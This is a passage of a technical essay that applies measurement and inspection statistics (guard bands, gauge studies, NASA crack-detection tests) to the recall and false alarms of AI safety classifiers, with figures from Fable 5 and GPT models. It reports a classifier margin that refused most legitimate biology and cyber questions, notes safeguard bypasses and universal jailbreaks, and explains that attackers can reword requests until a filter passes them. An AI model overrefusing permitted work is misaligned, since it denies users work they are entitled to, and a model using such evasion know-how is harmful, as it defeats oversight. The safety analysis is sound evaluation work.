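The last column shows *simple acceptance*, where the manufacturer accepts any reading up to the tolerance limit. Engineers also call this "shared risk", because the buyer and the seller both bear the consequences of mistakes. A part measured at exactly 10 is as likely to be bad as good. Simple acceptance may be tolerable if the gauge is precise enough that few parts fall in the doubtful region, so the two sides normally agree on a maximum uncertainty first.

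UKAS, the UK's accreditation body, shows what happens without that condition in *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024), which it wrote for the laboratories it oversees. In its example, an item with a tolerance of plus or minus 1 measures 0.5, so it passes. The item is almost certainly within tolerance if *u* is 0.1, but the chance falls to 37% if *u* is 2 and to 8% if *u* is 10. Some customers tell a laboratory to ignore uncertainty because they accept the risk, but UKAS replies that they can't accept a risk that nobody can state.

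Under the cost rule, the width of a guard band implies how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Rejecting any part with more than a 5% chance of being bad is right if a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. The default rule in ISO 14253-1, an international standard for checking machined parts, sets *w* at 2*u*, which keeps the chance of a wrong acceptance below 2.3% and implies a ratio of about 43. Simple acceptance implies that the two errors are equally bad.

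The band can also go on the other side of the limit. When police measure a car's speed, they most want to avoid wrongly prosecuting the driver. OIML gives an example with a limit of 100 km/h and a radar whose standard uncertainty is 2% of the speed. To be 99.9% sure that the driver was speeding, the police should issue a ticket only at 107 km/h or more. An AI company might want to use the same kind of band when deciding whether to ban a user.

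### What the 5% assumes

The calculation above treats the reading as the only information about the part. It uses a flat prior, which assumes that every true value was equally likely before the measurement. OIML allows this when earlier knowledge is limited compared with what the measurement adds.

A factory often knows more about its parts than a flat prior assumes. Suppose their true sizes follow a bell curve with mean 8 and standard deviation 0.5. A part that reads 10 is then much more likely to be a 9 that measured high than a part over the limit. By Bayes' rule, its chance of being too big is 0.23%, compared with 50% under the flat prior. For a part that reads 9.18, the chance falls from 5% to about 0.003%. The guard band would make this factory scrap good parts while catching almost no oversized ones.

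For a safety filter, the choice of prior matters even more. Suppose the filter in the worked example may pass an exchange only if it has at most a 5% chance of being harmful. A developer who treats harmful and harmless exchanges as equally likely before scoring would set the threshold at 1.26, and the filter would flag about 10% of harmless traffic, or a million exchanges a day. A developer who uses the true base rate of 1 in 100,000 would set it at 4.14, and 56 of the 100 harmful exchanges would get through. Both could truthfully say that they had capped the risk at 5%, so a company making this claim has to say which prior it used.

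A 5% cap on its own is far too weak when harm is this rare. About 0.001% of unfiltered exchanges are harmful, so a company could meet the cap on average without running any filter.

### One item and a whole production run

The risk in the table is what OIML calls a specific risk, the chance of being wrong about one item with a known reading. A manufacturer also needs to know how many mistakes it will make over a whole production run. This is the global risk, and it depends on both the gauge and how many parts fall near the limit.

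One of OIML's examples is a supplier of 1,500-ohm resistors with a tolerance of 0.2 ohms either way. The machine's output has a standard deviation of 0.12 ohms, so about 10 resistors in every 100 are out of tolerance. The supplier could buy a better machine but decides that it is cheaper to inspect. Its meter has a standard uncertainty of 0.04 ohms, and it accepts readings within 0.18 ohms of the target, which leaves a narrow guard band of 0.02 ohms on each side. In an average batch of 100:

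- 83 good resistors pass and 7 fail
- 9 bad resistors fail and 1 passes

About 99% of the resistors shipped are good. The price is that 7 of the 16 rejects, or 44%, were good too.

A resistor that reads exactly at the acceptance limit has about a 16% chance of being out of tolerance, even allowing for what the supplier knows about the machine. The average risk is much lower because most accepted resistors read well inside the limit. A low global risk therefore doesn't guarantee that every accepted item is safe.

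The supplier can also start from a global target and calculate the guard band from it. In an OIML example, a maker of ball bearings wants no more than 0.1% of its output to be bad bearings that pass. About 4.2% of the bearings exceed the limit of 2 micrometres of wobble, and the tester has a standard uncertainty of 0.25 micrometres. The maker can meet its target by accepting only readings up to about 1.7 micrometres. Of every 1,000 bearings made, it then rejects about 75 good ones and 41 bad ones, and ships about 1 bad one. (OIML's text describes the good bearings rejected as 7.5% of the rejected bearings, but its formula gives a share of all bearings made.)

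These global risks are shares of everything made, so they are a poor measure for a safety filter. In the worked example with the threshold at 3.29, the filter misses 24% of the harmful exchanges, yet the global risk is only 0.00024%.

### Checking the gauge and the inspector

An engineer needs to know *u* to calculate a guard band, so she first tests the gauge, usually with a repeatability and reproducibility study. ASTM, an American standards body, defines repeatability in terms of the same person measuring the same item with the same equipment within a short time, and reproducibility in terms of different people measuring identical items by the same method.

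In a typical study, according to Quality Magazine, three people each measure 10 parts three times, for 90 readings in all. The parts should come from actual production and cover its normal range. The organiser hides the part numbers and shuffles the order so that nobody can repeat a remembered reading. The total measurement variance is the variance in one person's repeated readings plus the variance between people. If the standard deviations are 0.3 for repeated readings and 0.4 between people, the total standard deviation is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5, the figure in the first example.

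Ninety readings can agree closely and still be wrong, because a gauge that reads 0.3 too high does so for everyone. NIST's *Gauge R & R studies*, from the US standards institute's statistics handbook, therefore also covers bias, drift and differences between gauges. In *Dimensional Measurement Uncertainty from Data. Part 2*, Doiron warns that the standard study produces nothing like the actual uncertainty.

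The warning applies to AI classifiers. A classifier that scores the same text twice will usually give the same score or nearly so, so it would do very well on repeatability even if it were useless. It would be more informative to reword one request in many ways, translate it, or place it in a longer conversation, and then measure how much the score changes. Because the meaning stays the same, any change in the score is measurement error.

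In some inspections, a person judges the item without a gauge, for example by deciding whether a weld looks sound. ISO's *Selected illustrations of attribute agreement analysis* (2010) explains how to test these judgements. Three to five inspectors each judge more than 20 items, two or three times, in random order. The analyst then checks whether each inspector is consistent, whether the inspectors agree with each other, and whether they agree with the correct answer, if it is known.

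In one of ISO's examples, Carol, Fiona and Kaka each judge 20 liquid crystal displays twice. Five of the displays are bad. Carol is always right, but Fiona passes one bad display both times and Kaka rejects one good display both times, so all three agree on only 18 of the 20. Because all three repeat their own verdicts perfectly, a test of self-consistency alone would have missed both problems.

Raw agreement can be misleading because people sometimes agree by chance. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

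κ = (P_obs − P_exp) / (1 − P_exp)

P_obs is the observed rate of agreement, and P_exp is the rate expected by chance. Fiona rejects 4 displays and Kaka rejects 6, so they would agree 62% of the time by chance. They agree 90% of the time, which gives a kappa of 0.74. ISO says that users typically require at least 0.7, and that a value under 0.4 means the system is inadequate. The correction for chance can be large. In an example from Quality Magazine, inspectors agree 74.3% of the time, but kappa is only 0.356.

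Fiona and Kaka meet the usual minimum kappa even though Fiona missed one of the five bad displays. That is only one mistake in a tiny sample, but it shows that an acceptable kappa doesn't guarantee acceptable recall.

### Labels of harm

Developers train a safety classifier on examples that people or other models have labeled harmful or harmless, then measure its error rates on more examples labeled the same way. If the labels are wrong, the measured error rates will be wrong too.

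When harm is rare, even careful labellers can produce a set of "harmful" labels that are mostly wrong. Suppose they wrongly mark 2% of harmless exchanges as harmful, and 1 exchange in 100,000 is truly harmful. A million labelled exchanges would then include 10 harmful ones and about 20,000 harmless ones marked as harmful. A perfect classifier would flag only the 10, so its recall measured against these labels would be 0.05%. Training on the labels would mostly teach the classifier to copy the labellers' mistakes.

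Tighter standards for labellers would help, but not enough. In one of UKAS's examples, which covers tests that rely on human judgement, such as classifying a smell, the examiner must be at least 99.5% reliable in a daily proficiency test. Labellers with an error rate of 0.5% would still produce 5,000 false cases in a million exchanges. For false cases to be fewer than real ones, labellers would have to mislabel fewer than 1 in 100,000 harmless exchanges.

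A second labeller helps more. If two people each mislabel 2% of harmless exchanges, and their mistakes are independent, they will both be wrong on 0.04%, or 400 in a million. But their mistakes won't be independent, because an exchange that confuses one person is likely to confuse the other.

Labelling only the exchanges that the filter flags is better still. In the worked example with the threshold at 3.29, a 2% labelling error rate on the day's 5,010 false alarms produces about 100 false cases, which is comparable with the 76 real ones. The labelling error rate would probably be higher than 2%, since flagged exchanges tend to look suspicious, and this approach gives no information about the harmful exchanges that the filter passed.

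Agreement studies have the same problem. ISO advises choosing samples that represent the whole production process, but a representative sample of 1,000 exchanges would almost certainly contain no harmful ones. Two labellers who each marked a random 2% as harmful would agree 96% of the time by chance alone, with a kappa of zero. The organiser has to add harmful and borderline examples, so the result depends partly on how many she adds and how hard they are to label.

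Labellers sometimes disagree without either making a mistake. Anthropic's public guide to the cyber classifiers on Fable 5 describes a class of high-risk work, such as penetration testing and writing exploits, that professionals do every day. According to the guide, whether this work is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing it and with what authorisation. A labeller who sees only the text can't know this, so two labellers may give the same request different labels because they imagined different users.

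The guide is also meant to block searches for software vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find. To apply that rule, a labeller has to know what those models can currently do. The correct label for the same request will change when a competitor releases a better model.

### The safety margin on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and suspended it three days later, when the US government imposed export controls after a report of a way to bypass its safeguards. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026), published at the end of that month, explains that the company had deliberately set the classifiers to trigger on requests it knew were likely to be benign, so that a request had to look very clearly safe to get through. This safety margin was much larger than at any earlier launch. Anthropic expected it to frustrate users but accepted this in order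 to make the model's other abilities widely available.

For cybersecurity, the public guide sorts requests into four classes:

| Class | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | ransomware, spyware, sabotage of power or water systems | block |
| High-risk dual use | penetration testing, writing exploits | block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | allow many, but block a large fraction |
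| Benign | debugging, log analysis, installing patches | allow, apart from some false alarms |

The margin covers much of the third class and some of the fourth. Anthropic says it can adjust the margin's size to be more confident of catching harmful requests.

Unlike an ordinary guard band, the margin is also meant to limit the harm from jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks push the model only slightly past the point where the classifier would normally stop it. Anthropic argues that with a wide margin, these small breaches let through requests that were probably harmless anyway. The company placed the jailbreaks reported by the end of June in this minor category. It also said that when the model returned, the retrained cyber classifier would flag even more harmless requests during routine coding.

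Independent testers roughly measured this drawback before the suspension, and *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, collects their results. The testing company Artificial Analysis found that about 8% of the tasks in its index, mostly science questions, fell back to the weaker Opus 4.8. Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks.

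Vals AI scored Fable 5 twice, once with Opus 4.8 answering whatever Fable 5 refused and once with every refusal counted as a failure. On Vals AI's overall index, the two scores were close, at 75.14% and 74.92%. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, counting refusals as failures lowered the score from 93.18% to 55.56% and the model's rank from second to 94th. Opus 4.8 answered only the questions that Fable 5 refused, so the classifiers must have blocked at least 37% of the questions on that test.

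Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of questions on biology and cybersecurity. These were exam questions, so nearly all of the refusals were presumably false alarms. A single false alarm rate for all traffic hides how much the effect of a safety margin varies between users. Someone who mostly writes code might hardly notice the margin, while a biologist could find the model close to unusable.

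The benchmark figures also overstate the harm because most users of Anthropic's own apps got an answer from Opus 4.8, a weaker model, instead of a refusal. On Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% on those diverted to Opus 4.8. This suggests a moderate loss of quality, but the diverted tasks may also have been harder.

Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* described the filters as almost certainly stricter than those on any other frontier model. Such strictness could be sensible for a model with unusual abilities, but it is hard to say whether this margin was the right width, because the published results show only the drawbacks of the extra width and not the number of harmful requests it caught.

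### How Anthropic narrowed the margin in August

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how the company achieved the 85% cut in biology fallbacks. At launch it had intentionally blocked almost all biology queries, because building a finer classifier first would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. It then rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, describing harmless uses in much more detail, and asked internal and external experts to comment. It used the rules to produce new training data and retrained the classifier. Questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology should now trigger it far less often.

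Metrologists would expect a better instrument to reduce both false rejections and false acceptances. OIML compares two gauges on the same production line under simple acceptance, one five times as precise as the other. The more precise gauge cuts the share of output that is good but rejected from about 1.5% to 0.07%, and the share that is bad but accepted from about 0.1% to 0.04%.

In the worked example, improving the classifier by half a standard deviation would be enough to cut flags by 85% without the loss of recall that comes from raising the threshold alone. Suppose that retraining moved the average score of harmful exchanges from 4 to 4.5 and left the harmless scores unchanged. The company could then raise the threshold to 3.79, cut false alarms by 85% and keep recall at 76%.

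So Anthropic may well have narrowed the margin without letting any additional dangerous requests through. It says it verified that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it did not give the miss rate for either the old or the new classifier.

Anthropic's rewriting of the rules also explains part of the fall, because it changed what the classifier was supposed to block as well as how accurately it did so. A factory can reduce its scrap by buying a better gauge or by loosening the tolerances on the drawing, and an 85% cut in rejects looks the same either way. Relaxing the rules was probably right here, since there is no need to block a schoolchild's question about cells, but that part of the cut doesn't measure how good the classifier is.

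Some margin remains, because Fable 5 still passes dual-use work, including molecular design, to a weaker model, now Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes Fable 5 unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

### Whether the margin could be calculated

The safety margin has the same purpose as a guard band, and the August change suggests that it changes in the same way when the instrument improves. But calling it a "margin" shouldn't give anyone as much confidence as a calculated guard band would. UKAS allows arbitrary guard bands, but says that a laboratory using one must still calculate the probability of a wrong acceptance if it wants to report that probability. Anthropic has reported a wide margin without that probability.

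A full calculation in the style of JCGM 106 isn't possible at present. OIML's procedures apply to an item with a single measurable property that has an essentially unique true value, and they treat the tolerance limit as a fixed constant. Anthropic's four classes are a written limit of a sort, but they only rank requests by danger. There is no unit for measuring how much more dangerous a ransomware request is than a debugging request. The limit also changes whenever other models improve.

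A rougher calculation would still be useful. Anthropic could ask several experts to pick requests on the line between low-risk and high-risk work, and keep the ones they agree on. It could then reword each request in many ways and measure the spread of the classifier's scores. If the spread followed a bell curve, a threshold 1.645 standard deviations below the average score would let through about 5% of the rewordings. The company could publish that figure along with the share of harmless traffic the same threshold blocks, so users could see how much protection the margin gives in return for blocking that traffic.

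Even that figure would apply only to people who phrase their requests naturally. A gauge's errors are random, but an attacker can keep rewording a request until it scores low enough. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is over 99%.

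## Demonstrating a detection rate before use

Anthropic has published no miss rate for Fable 5's classifiers. NASA, by contrast, requires evidence of a detection rate before relying on an inspection of a metal part whose failure could kill astronauts. The evidence must show with 95% confidence that the inspection finds at least 90% of cracks of a stated size. It comes from trial inspections of specimens with independently measured cracks.

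The main reference is the US Department of Defense's *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009), which engineers call MIL-HDBK-1823A. The handbook is only guidance, but NASA's inspection standard accepts its method.

### From known cracks to a curve

Engineers usually make the specimens by bending or stretching metal plates until cracks grow in them. After the trial, they may cut the plates open to measure each crack exactly. *NASA NDE Fracture Critical Detectable Flaw Sizes History and Methodology* (Parker, Koshti and colleagues, 2023) says the handbook recommends 40 cracks if the instrument gives a reading, and 60 if the inspector only reports a hit or a miss. The sizes should run from cracks that inspectors rarely find to cracks that they nearly always find. Cracks far outside this range add little information, because the engineer already knows whether the inspector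 will find them.

Write *a* for the size of a crack and *â* ("a-hat") for the height of its signal. AFGROW's *POD Analysis*, part of a handbook on designing structures that tolerate damage, fits a straight line to the logarithms:

ln â = B₀ + B₁ ln a + δ

δ covers everything that makes two cracks of the same size give different signals. It follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ_δ. The inspector reports a crack when the signal reaches the threshold, â_dec, which happens when δ is at least ln â_dec − B₀ − B₁ ln a. Working out the probability of this and dividing through by B₁ gives the POD curve:

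POD(a) = Φ((ln a − μ)/σ)

μ = (ln â_dec − B₀)/B₁

σ = σ_δ/B₁

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. The inspector finds half of the cracks whose log size is μ, and a smaller σ makes the detection rate rise more steeply with crack size.

The formula assumes that the line is straight, that the scatter around it follows a bell curve, and that the scatter is the same at every crack size. An engineer can check these three assumptions against the data. If the inspector reports only hits and misses, the engineer instead looks for the values of μ and σ that make the observed results most likely. This calculation can fail if every crack the inspector found is larger than every crack she missed, because the data then don't show how steeply the detection rate rises with crack size.

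Designers need a single size from the curve, and they normally use *a90*, the size at which recall is 90%:

a90 = exp(μ + 1.28σ)

An estimate from a few dozen cracks could be too low by chance, so engineers report an upper 95% confidence bound on it, called *a90/95*. If they repeated the trial many times, about 95% of these bounds would be at or above the true a90. *Reliably Detectable Flaw Size for NDE Methods that Use Calibration* (Koshti, 2017) gives an example with 11 cracks and an eddy-current instrument, which detects cracks by how they disturb electric currents in the metal. At a threshold of 2.64 volts, a90 is 0.041 inches and a90/95 is 0.048 inches.

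Engineers then design the part to tolerate cracks that the inspection can miss. Parker and colleagues explain that NASA's analysts assume a crack of the certified size in the worst place on the part, and calculate whether it could grow enough to cause a failure during the part's life. An inspector can miss small cracks without putting anyone in danger, as long as the certified size is right.

### What happens when the threshold moves

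The threshold appears in the formula for μ but not the one for σ, so raising it moves the whole curve toward larger cracks without changing its steepness on a log scale.

In an invented example, a 1 mm crack typically gives a signal of 20, doubling the crack's size quadruples the signal (so B₁ = 2), and σ_δ is 0.5. Sound metal in this example typically gives a signal of 10, with the same scatter.

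| Threshold | False alarm rate | Recall for 2 mm cracks | a90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.3% | 99.7% | 1.4 mm |
| 40 | 0.28% | 92% | 1.9 mm |
| 80 | 0.002% | 50% | 2.8 mm |

Each time the threshold doubles, a90 grows by about 41%. A recall figure therefore applies only to one threshold and one size of crack. An AI company that raises a filter's threshold after testing it can no longer rely on the recall it measured.

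### Finding 29 cracks out of 29

Sometimes a designer cares about only one crack size. In that case the inspector can try to find 29 cracks of that size, mixed in with sound specimens, and she passes if she finds them all. If her true recall were 90%, she would pass with probability

0.9²⁹ = 4.7%

A worse inspector would be even less likely to pass, so passing is good evidence that an inspector's recall is above 90%. With 28 cracks, an inspector with 90% recall would have a 5.2% chance of passing, which is just too high for 95% confidence.

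An inspector who misses one of the 29 can continue with 17 new cracks, because finding 45 out of 46 also passes under AFGROW's table. If her true recall is 90%, this second chance raises her overall chance of passing to about 7%. A developer who tweaks a filter after every failure and starts again gets many more chances. If the tweaks left recall at 90%, the filter would still have a 38% chance of passing at least one of ten separate 29-example tests.

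Good inspectors also often fail the test. Someone with a true recall of 97.6% fails half the time, and someone with 99.5% fails about one time in seven. Even a perfect inspector who passes can claim a recall of only 90%. According to AFGROW, the result also doesn't show how recall changes with crack size, which is one reason engineers now prefer to fit the whole curve.

The same arithmetic works for higher targets. To show a recall of *R* with 95% confidence and no misses, a tester needs *n* examples, where

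n = ln 0.05 / ln R, rounded up

This is close to 3 divided by the miss rate. The last two columns below show what each target would require of the filter in the worked example, which currently has a threshold of 3.29 and a recall of 76%.

| Recall to show | Examples needed with no misses | Examples needed with one miss | Threshold that gives this recall | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
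| 90% | 29 | 46 | 2.72 | 33,000 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 1.67 | 470,000 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | 0.91 | 1.8 million |

A filter set exactly at one of these thresholds would have about a 5% chance of passing its test, so a developer who wanted to pass would have to set the threshold even lower.

Harmful prompts are much easier to produce than cracked metal, and a language model could write 2,995 of them in an afternoon. But the calculation is valid only if each example is an independent draw from the population the filter will face. If the 2,995 prompts were rewordings of 30 requests, and the filter treated all versions of a request alike, the test would provide little more evidence than a test of 30 prompts.

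### NASA's test with ten cracks

Even 29 cracked specimens can be hard to make. *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration* (Koshti, Parker and colleagues, 2021) describes a NASA method that can work with as few as ten. It uses the height of each signal, which contains more information than a hit-or-miss result.

The engineer takes readings from at least ten cracks of the target size and at least 40 places with no crack. She then calculates two signal levels:

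highest threshold = average crack signal − k₁ × standard deviation of crack signals

lowest threshold = average sound signal + k₂ × standard deviation of sound signals

At or below the highest threshold, recall is at least 90% with 95% confidence. At or above the lowest threshold, the false alarm rate is at most 1% with 95% confidence. NASA has no fixed limit on false alarms, so the 1% is a recommendation. The guidebook gives *k₁* and *k₂*, which are larger for small samples. For ten cracks, *k₁* is about 2.36, compared with 1.28 if the engineer knew the true average and standard deviation.

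The inspection passes if the lowest threshold is below the highest, and the engineer can then choose any threshold in between. If a missed crack is the greater danger, she can choose the lowest. Otherwise the inspection fails, and she can accept more false alarms, improve the instrument, or try again with larger cracks if the part can tolerate them. If the two thresholds are close, she can also add specimens, but they must be new, because measuring the same cracks again is not allowed.

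The filter in the worked example would probably fail. If ten harmful exchanges had an average score of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, the threshold could be no higher than about 1.6 to meet the detection requirement. If forty harmless exchanges had an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, it could be no lower than about 2.9 to meet the false alarm limit, so no threshold would meet both. An AI company has almost unlimited harmless traffic, which would bring the lowest threshold down to about 2.33, but the company would still need around 45 harmful examples to pass. Even then, the 1% false alarm limit, which may suit a spacecraft part, would be far too loose for this filter because it would allow 100,000 false alarms a day.

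The method also assumes that the signals, or their logarithms, follow a bell curve, and ten readings are too few to check this. Koshti and colleagues want engineers to support the assumption with the physics of the instrument and larger sets of past data, but nobody has comparable physics for a classifier's scores. Jailbreaks could easily produce a cluster of very low scores that ten examples would miss. Counting hits and misses is safer because it requires no assumption about how the scores are distributed. Some methods of choosing a threshold from a calibration set don't require one either.

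### The crack sizes that NASA had to revisit

NASA doesn't require every inspector to take a test. For common methods such as X-rays and fluorescent dye, its standard lists crack sizes that nearly all qualified inspectors should find, and most of its human spaceflight designs use these sizes. Parker and colleagues traced the list back 50 years and found that most of the sizes do not meet the claimed standard, so inspectors could miss cracks larger than designers had allowed for.

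Several of the sizes came from a 1973 study by Bishop for the Space Shuttle, in which five to seven inspectors per method examined 420 cracks. The study was pioneering but had serious faults.

- **It mixed cracks of different sizes.** There were too few cracks of any one size, so Bishop grouped them and labelled each group with its smallest crack. One group for eddy-current inspection ran from 0.017 to 0.178 inches deep. Finding the deep cracks therefore counted as evidence that the inspector could find shallow ones.
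- **The cracks were unusually easy to see.** The manufacturers had etched the specimens with chemicals, which left many cracks visible to the naked eye. Etching is normal before a dye inspection but not before X-ray or eddy-current inspection.
- **Some results were extrapolations.** When an inspector did not reach 90% recall with 95% confidence on the available cracks, Bishop estimated the size at which she would have done so.
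- **Every specimen had a crack.** The study could not measure false alarms, and an inspector who reported cracks everywhere would have had perfect recall.

Another engineer, Salkowski, criticised the grouping in 1995, but Parker and colleagues found no reanalysis of the data before 2022. They note that NASA has used the sizes successfully in many programmes. That record is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if dangerous cracks are rare, a poor inspection can go for decades without causing an accident. An AI company should be equally careful about treating the absence of a catastrophe as evidence of high recall.

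NASA's new rules require at least ten inspectors and a false alarm rate for each of them.

### What could stand for the size of a crack

A larger crack is more dangerous and, up to a point, gives a stronger signal. This makes a single probability of detection (POD) curve useful, because the cracks an inspector is most likely to miss are also the ones that matter least. A safety filter would need a similar measure for harmful requests, one that tracks both how dangerous a request is and how easy it is to detect.

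Severity is the obvious candidate. OpenAI published refusal rates for attack prompts by severity in its system card for GPT-6 Astra and the smaller GPT-6 models. These rates cover only the models' own refusals, without the classifiers OpenAI runs in production, but they give some idea of whether more severe requests are easier to catch.

| Model | Biology, high risk | Biology, severe | Violence, moderate | Violence, severe |
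|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.8% | 10.3% | 21.6% | 48.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.3% | 98.2% | 94.7% | 98.3% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 85.8% | 81.3% | 89.5% | 90.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 73.8% | 73.0% | 77.0% | 89.3% |

For violence, all four models refused a larger share of the severe requests than of the less severe ones. For biology, two of the four refused a slightly smaller share, though the differences are small enough to be due to chance. Recall seems to rise with severity in some subjects, but not reliably enough to justify a curve.

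Severity describes what could happen if the model helps, but a classifier can only respond to what is in the text. A virologist's short question about a lab method might be far more dangerous than a teenager's lurid threat and much harder to distinguish from ordinary work.

Explicitness should predict recall better, since an openly harmful request gives the classifier clearer evidence. But explicitness has little to do with danger, so if a curve showed that a filter catches 99% of blatant requests and 40% of veiled ones, a company couldn't dismiss the veiled ones as too minor to matter.

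The length of a harmful project may be the best of these measures. OpenAI says it is less worried about a single biology answer getting through, because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help over many steps. If that is right, one missed answer is like a small crack, and the filter has to catch the project before it gets too far. Suppose a filter has a 20% chance of catching each harmful step, independently of the others. It would then flag at least one step in 91% of projects with 11 steps, so a90 would be 11 steps.

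But the steps are unlikely to be independent. An attacker can often reuse a jailbreak that works on one step for the next, and can also split a project between accounts so that each step looks harmless. An 11-step test with ordinary prompts would then badly overstate the protection.

For now, reporting recall separately for each kind of request makes more sense than putting them all on one scale. A tester could sort examples by subject, severity and explicitness, and report the hits and misses for each combination. For one combination, 29 independent examples would be enough to show 90% recall if the classifier missed none of them.

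### Reading a published recall figure

In July 2026, OpenAI reported that its safeguards had an early recall of 93.5% on prompts from red-teamers, people who attack a system to test it. The red-teamers were attempting six new tasks that stand in for work on novel biological threats, as part of OpenAI's preparation for more capable models. OpenAI described the sample as "key prompts" but did not report its size, the selection method, or a confidence bound.

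The number of prompts makes a large difference:

| Prompts tested | Caught | Recall | Lower 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 29 | 93.5% | 81% |
| 200 | 187 | 93.5% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 935 | 93.5% | 92% |

These bounds assume that the prompts are independent. Prompts written for the same task probably have a lot in common, so the true uncertainty could be much larger, especially with only six tasks.

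An average can also hide a weakness, as it did in Bishop's groups. If 80% of the prompts were easy and the safeguards caught 99% of them, an overall recall of 93.5% would mean they caught only about 72% of the hard ones.

OpenAI's recall figures for the GPT-5.6 monitoring system, 94.8% for biology and 80.6% for cybersecurity, also came without sample sizes. OpenAI did break them down, with the system catching 87.7% of harmful prompts and 89.7% of harmful answers in biology, and 74.9% and 79.8% in cybersecurity. But OpenAI gave one set of figures for all three GPT-5.6 models, even though only Sol and Terra have activation probes, which it trains separately for each model. NASA would treat the monitoring of the three models more like three inspectors, each of whom needs her own test unless good evidence shows that they perform alike.

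The true recall may be higher or lower than these figures. OpenAI made the test deliberately challenging, so the system may do better on ordinary misuse. But some of the examples came from OpenAI's own investigations, which could only cover misuse it had noticed. Synthetic examples may also be easier to catch than real ones, as etched cracks can be. In Koshti's eddy-current example, a real 0.052-inch crack gave only 49% of the signal from an artificial notch of the same size. An engineer can measure that difference and correct for it, but OpenAI has published no similar comparison between synthetic and real misuse.

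A measured detection rate can depend more on the choice of examples than on anything else. In OpenAI's standard test of severe biology requests, GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely 94.3% of the time, but it refused only 10.3% of the severe biology attacks in the table above. OpenAI points out that it designed those attacks to break earlier models, so the low figure doesn't show how the model handles ordinary traffic. The standard test, in turn, doesn't show how well the model resists a skilled attacker.

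The newer system card for GPT-6 Astra is better in some ways. It gives 95% confidence intervals for the attack tests, and their widths suggest a few hundred prompts in each category. Astra refused 98.2% of the severe biology attacks, with an interval from 96.8% to 99.5%. Half of the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, which makes it less likely that Astra had simply learned to recognise them. In the separate test of severe biology requests, Astra responded safely 99.8% of the time.

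These results still measure the model's refusals, and a user who gets past those also has to get past the classifiers. OpenAI tested Astra's misuse monitor on the same kind of mixed set as before, and describes the monitor's reasoning component as comparable to the one for GPT-5.5.

A POD report would contain more than this. The handbook sets out sections for the inspection system, the design of the experiment, individual test results and a summary. The equivalent for a safety filter would include:

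- the version of the classifier and its threshold
- the source of the harmful examples, and how many separate requests they represent
- hits and misses for each kind of request, with lower confidence bounds
- the false alarm rate on real traffic at the same threshold

OpenAI keeps its biological scenarios private because they could help an attacker, and that seems reasonable. But publishing the number of prompts and misses would reveal very little.

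### Who holds the specimens and who signs the result

NASA takes care to keep inspectors from influencing their own test results. Parker and colleagues describe blind trials in which each inspector gets the specimens in a different random order, with uncracked ones mixed in and labels that don't show which are cracked. An independent monitor watches at each site. Koshti and colleagues explain that an inspector who knew where a crack was could move the sensor to get the largest signal. A Fracture Control Board, which manages the risk of cracks, then reviews the study and decides whether to approve it.

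A company's developers can train a classifier on the test examples, so a blind test needs examples they have never seen. Such a test is difficult to arrange more than once, because running the examples through the company's system normally reveals them to the company.

Retesting a repaired filter on the same examples has a similar problem. OpenAI's automated search found an attack that worked on GPT-5.6's safeguards 10% of the time. After OpenAI improved the safeguards, it worked 0% of the time. This is good evidence that the repair stopped that attack, but much weaker evidence that it would stop a new one.

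After researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks their technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic did not say how many cases it tried. To show 99% recall with 95% confidence, it would have needed at least 299 cases, and the result would apply only to that technique.

Anthropic reports that researchers at the US Department of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested both the old and new versions of the safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is useful independent support, but Anthropic's account includes no recall figure or pass mark. Anthropic has since promised to give government testers early access to the safeguards on its most capable models and to provide staff to help with the tests.

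A developer may also release a model after an outside test goes badly. The UK's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests, in every round of its cybersecurity tests of GPT-5.6, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks the institute reported, and released the models even though the institute expected to find more. An ordinary attacker would have had a harder time, because the institute had unusual access, including to the monitor's reasoning. OpenAI may have been right to release the models, but it made the decision itself, on advice from its own Safety Advisory Group, whereas a NASA contractor needs the approval of the Fracture Control Board.

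Both companies have since given outside evaluators more access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These evaluators can publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

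These agreements should make it harder to hide a weak safeguard, but the right to publish a bad result is much weaker than the power to withhold approval. An evaluator with that power would also need a recall target that everyone agreed on before the test, and a supply of new harmful examples for each retest.

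## Choosing a threshold from calibration data with a statistical guarantee

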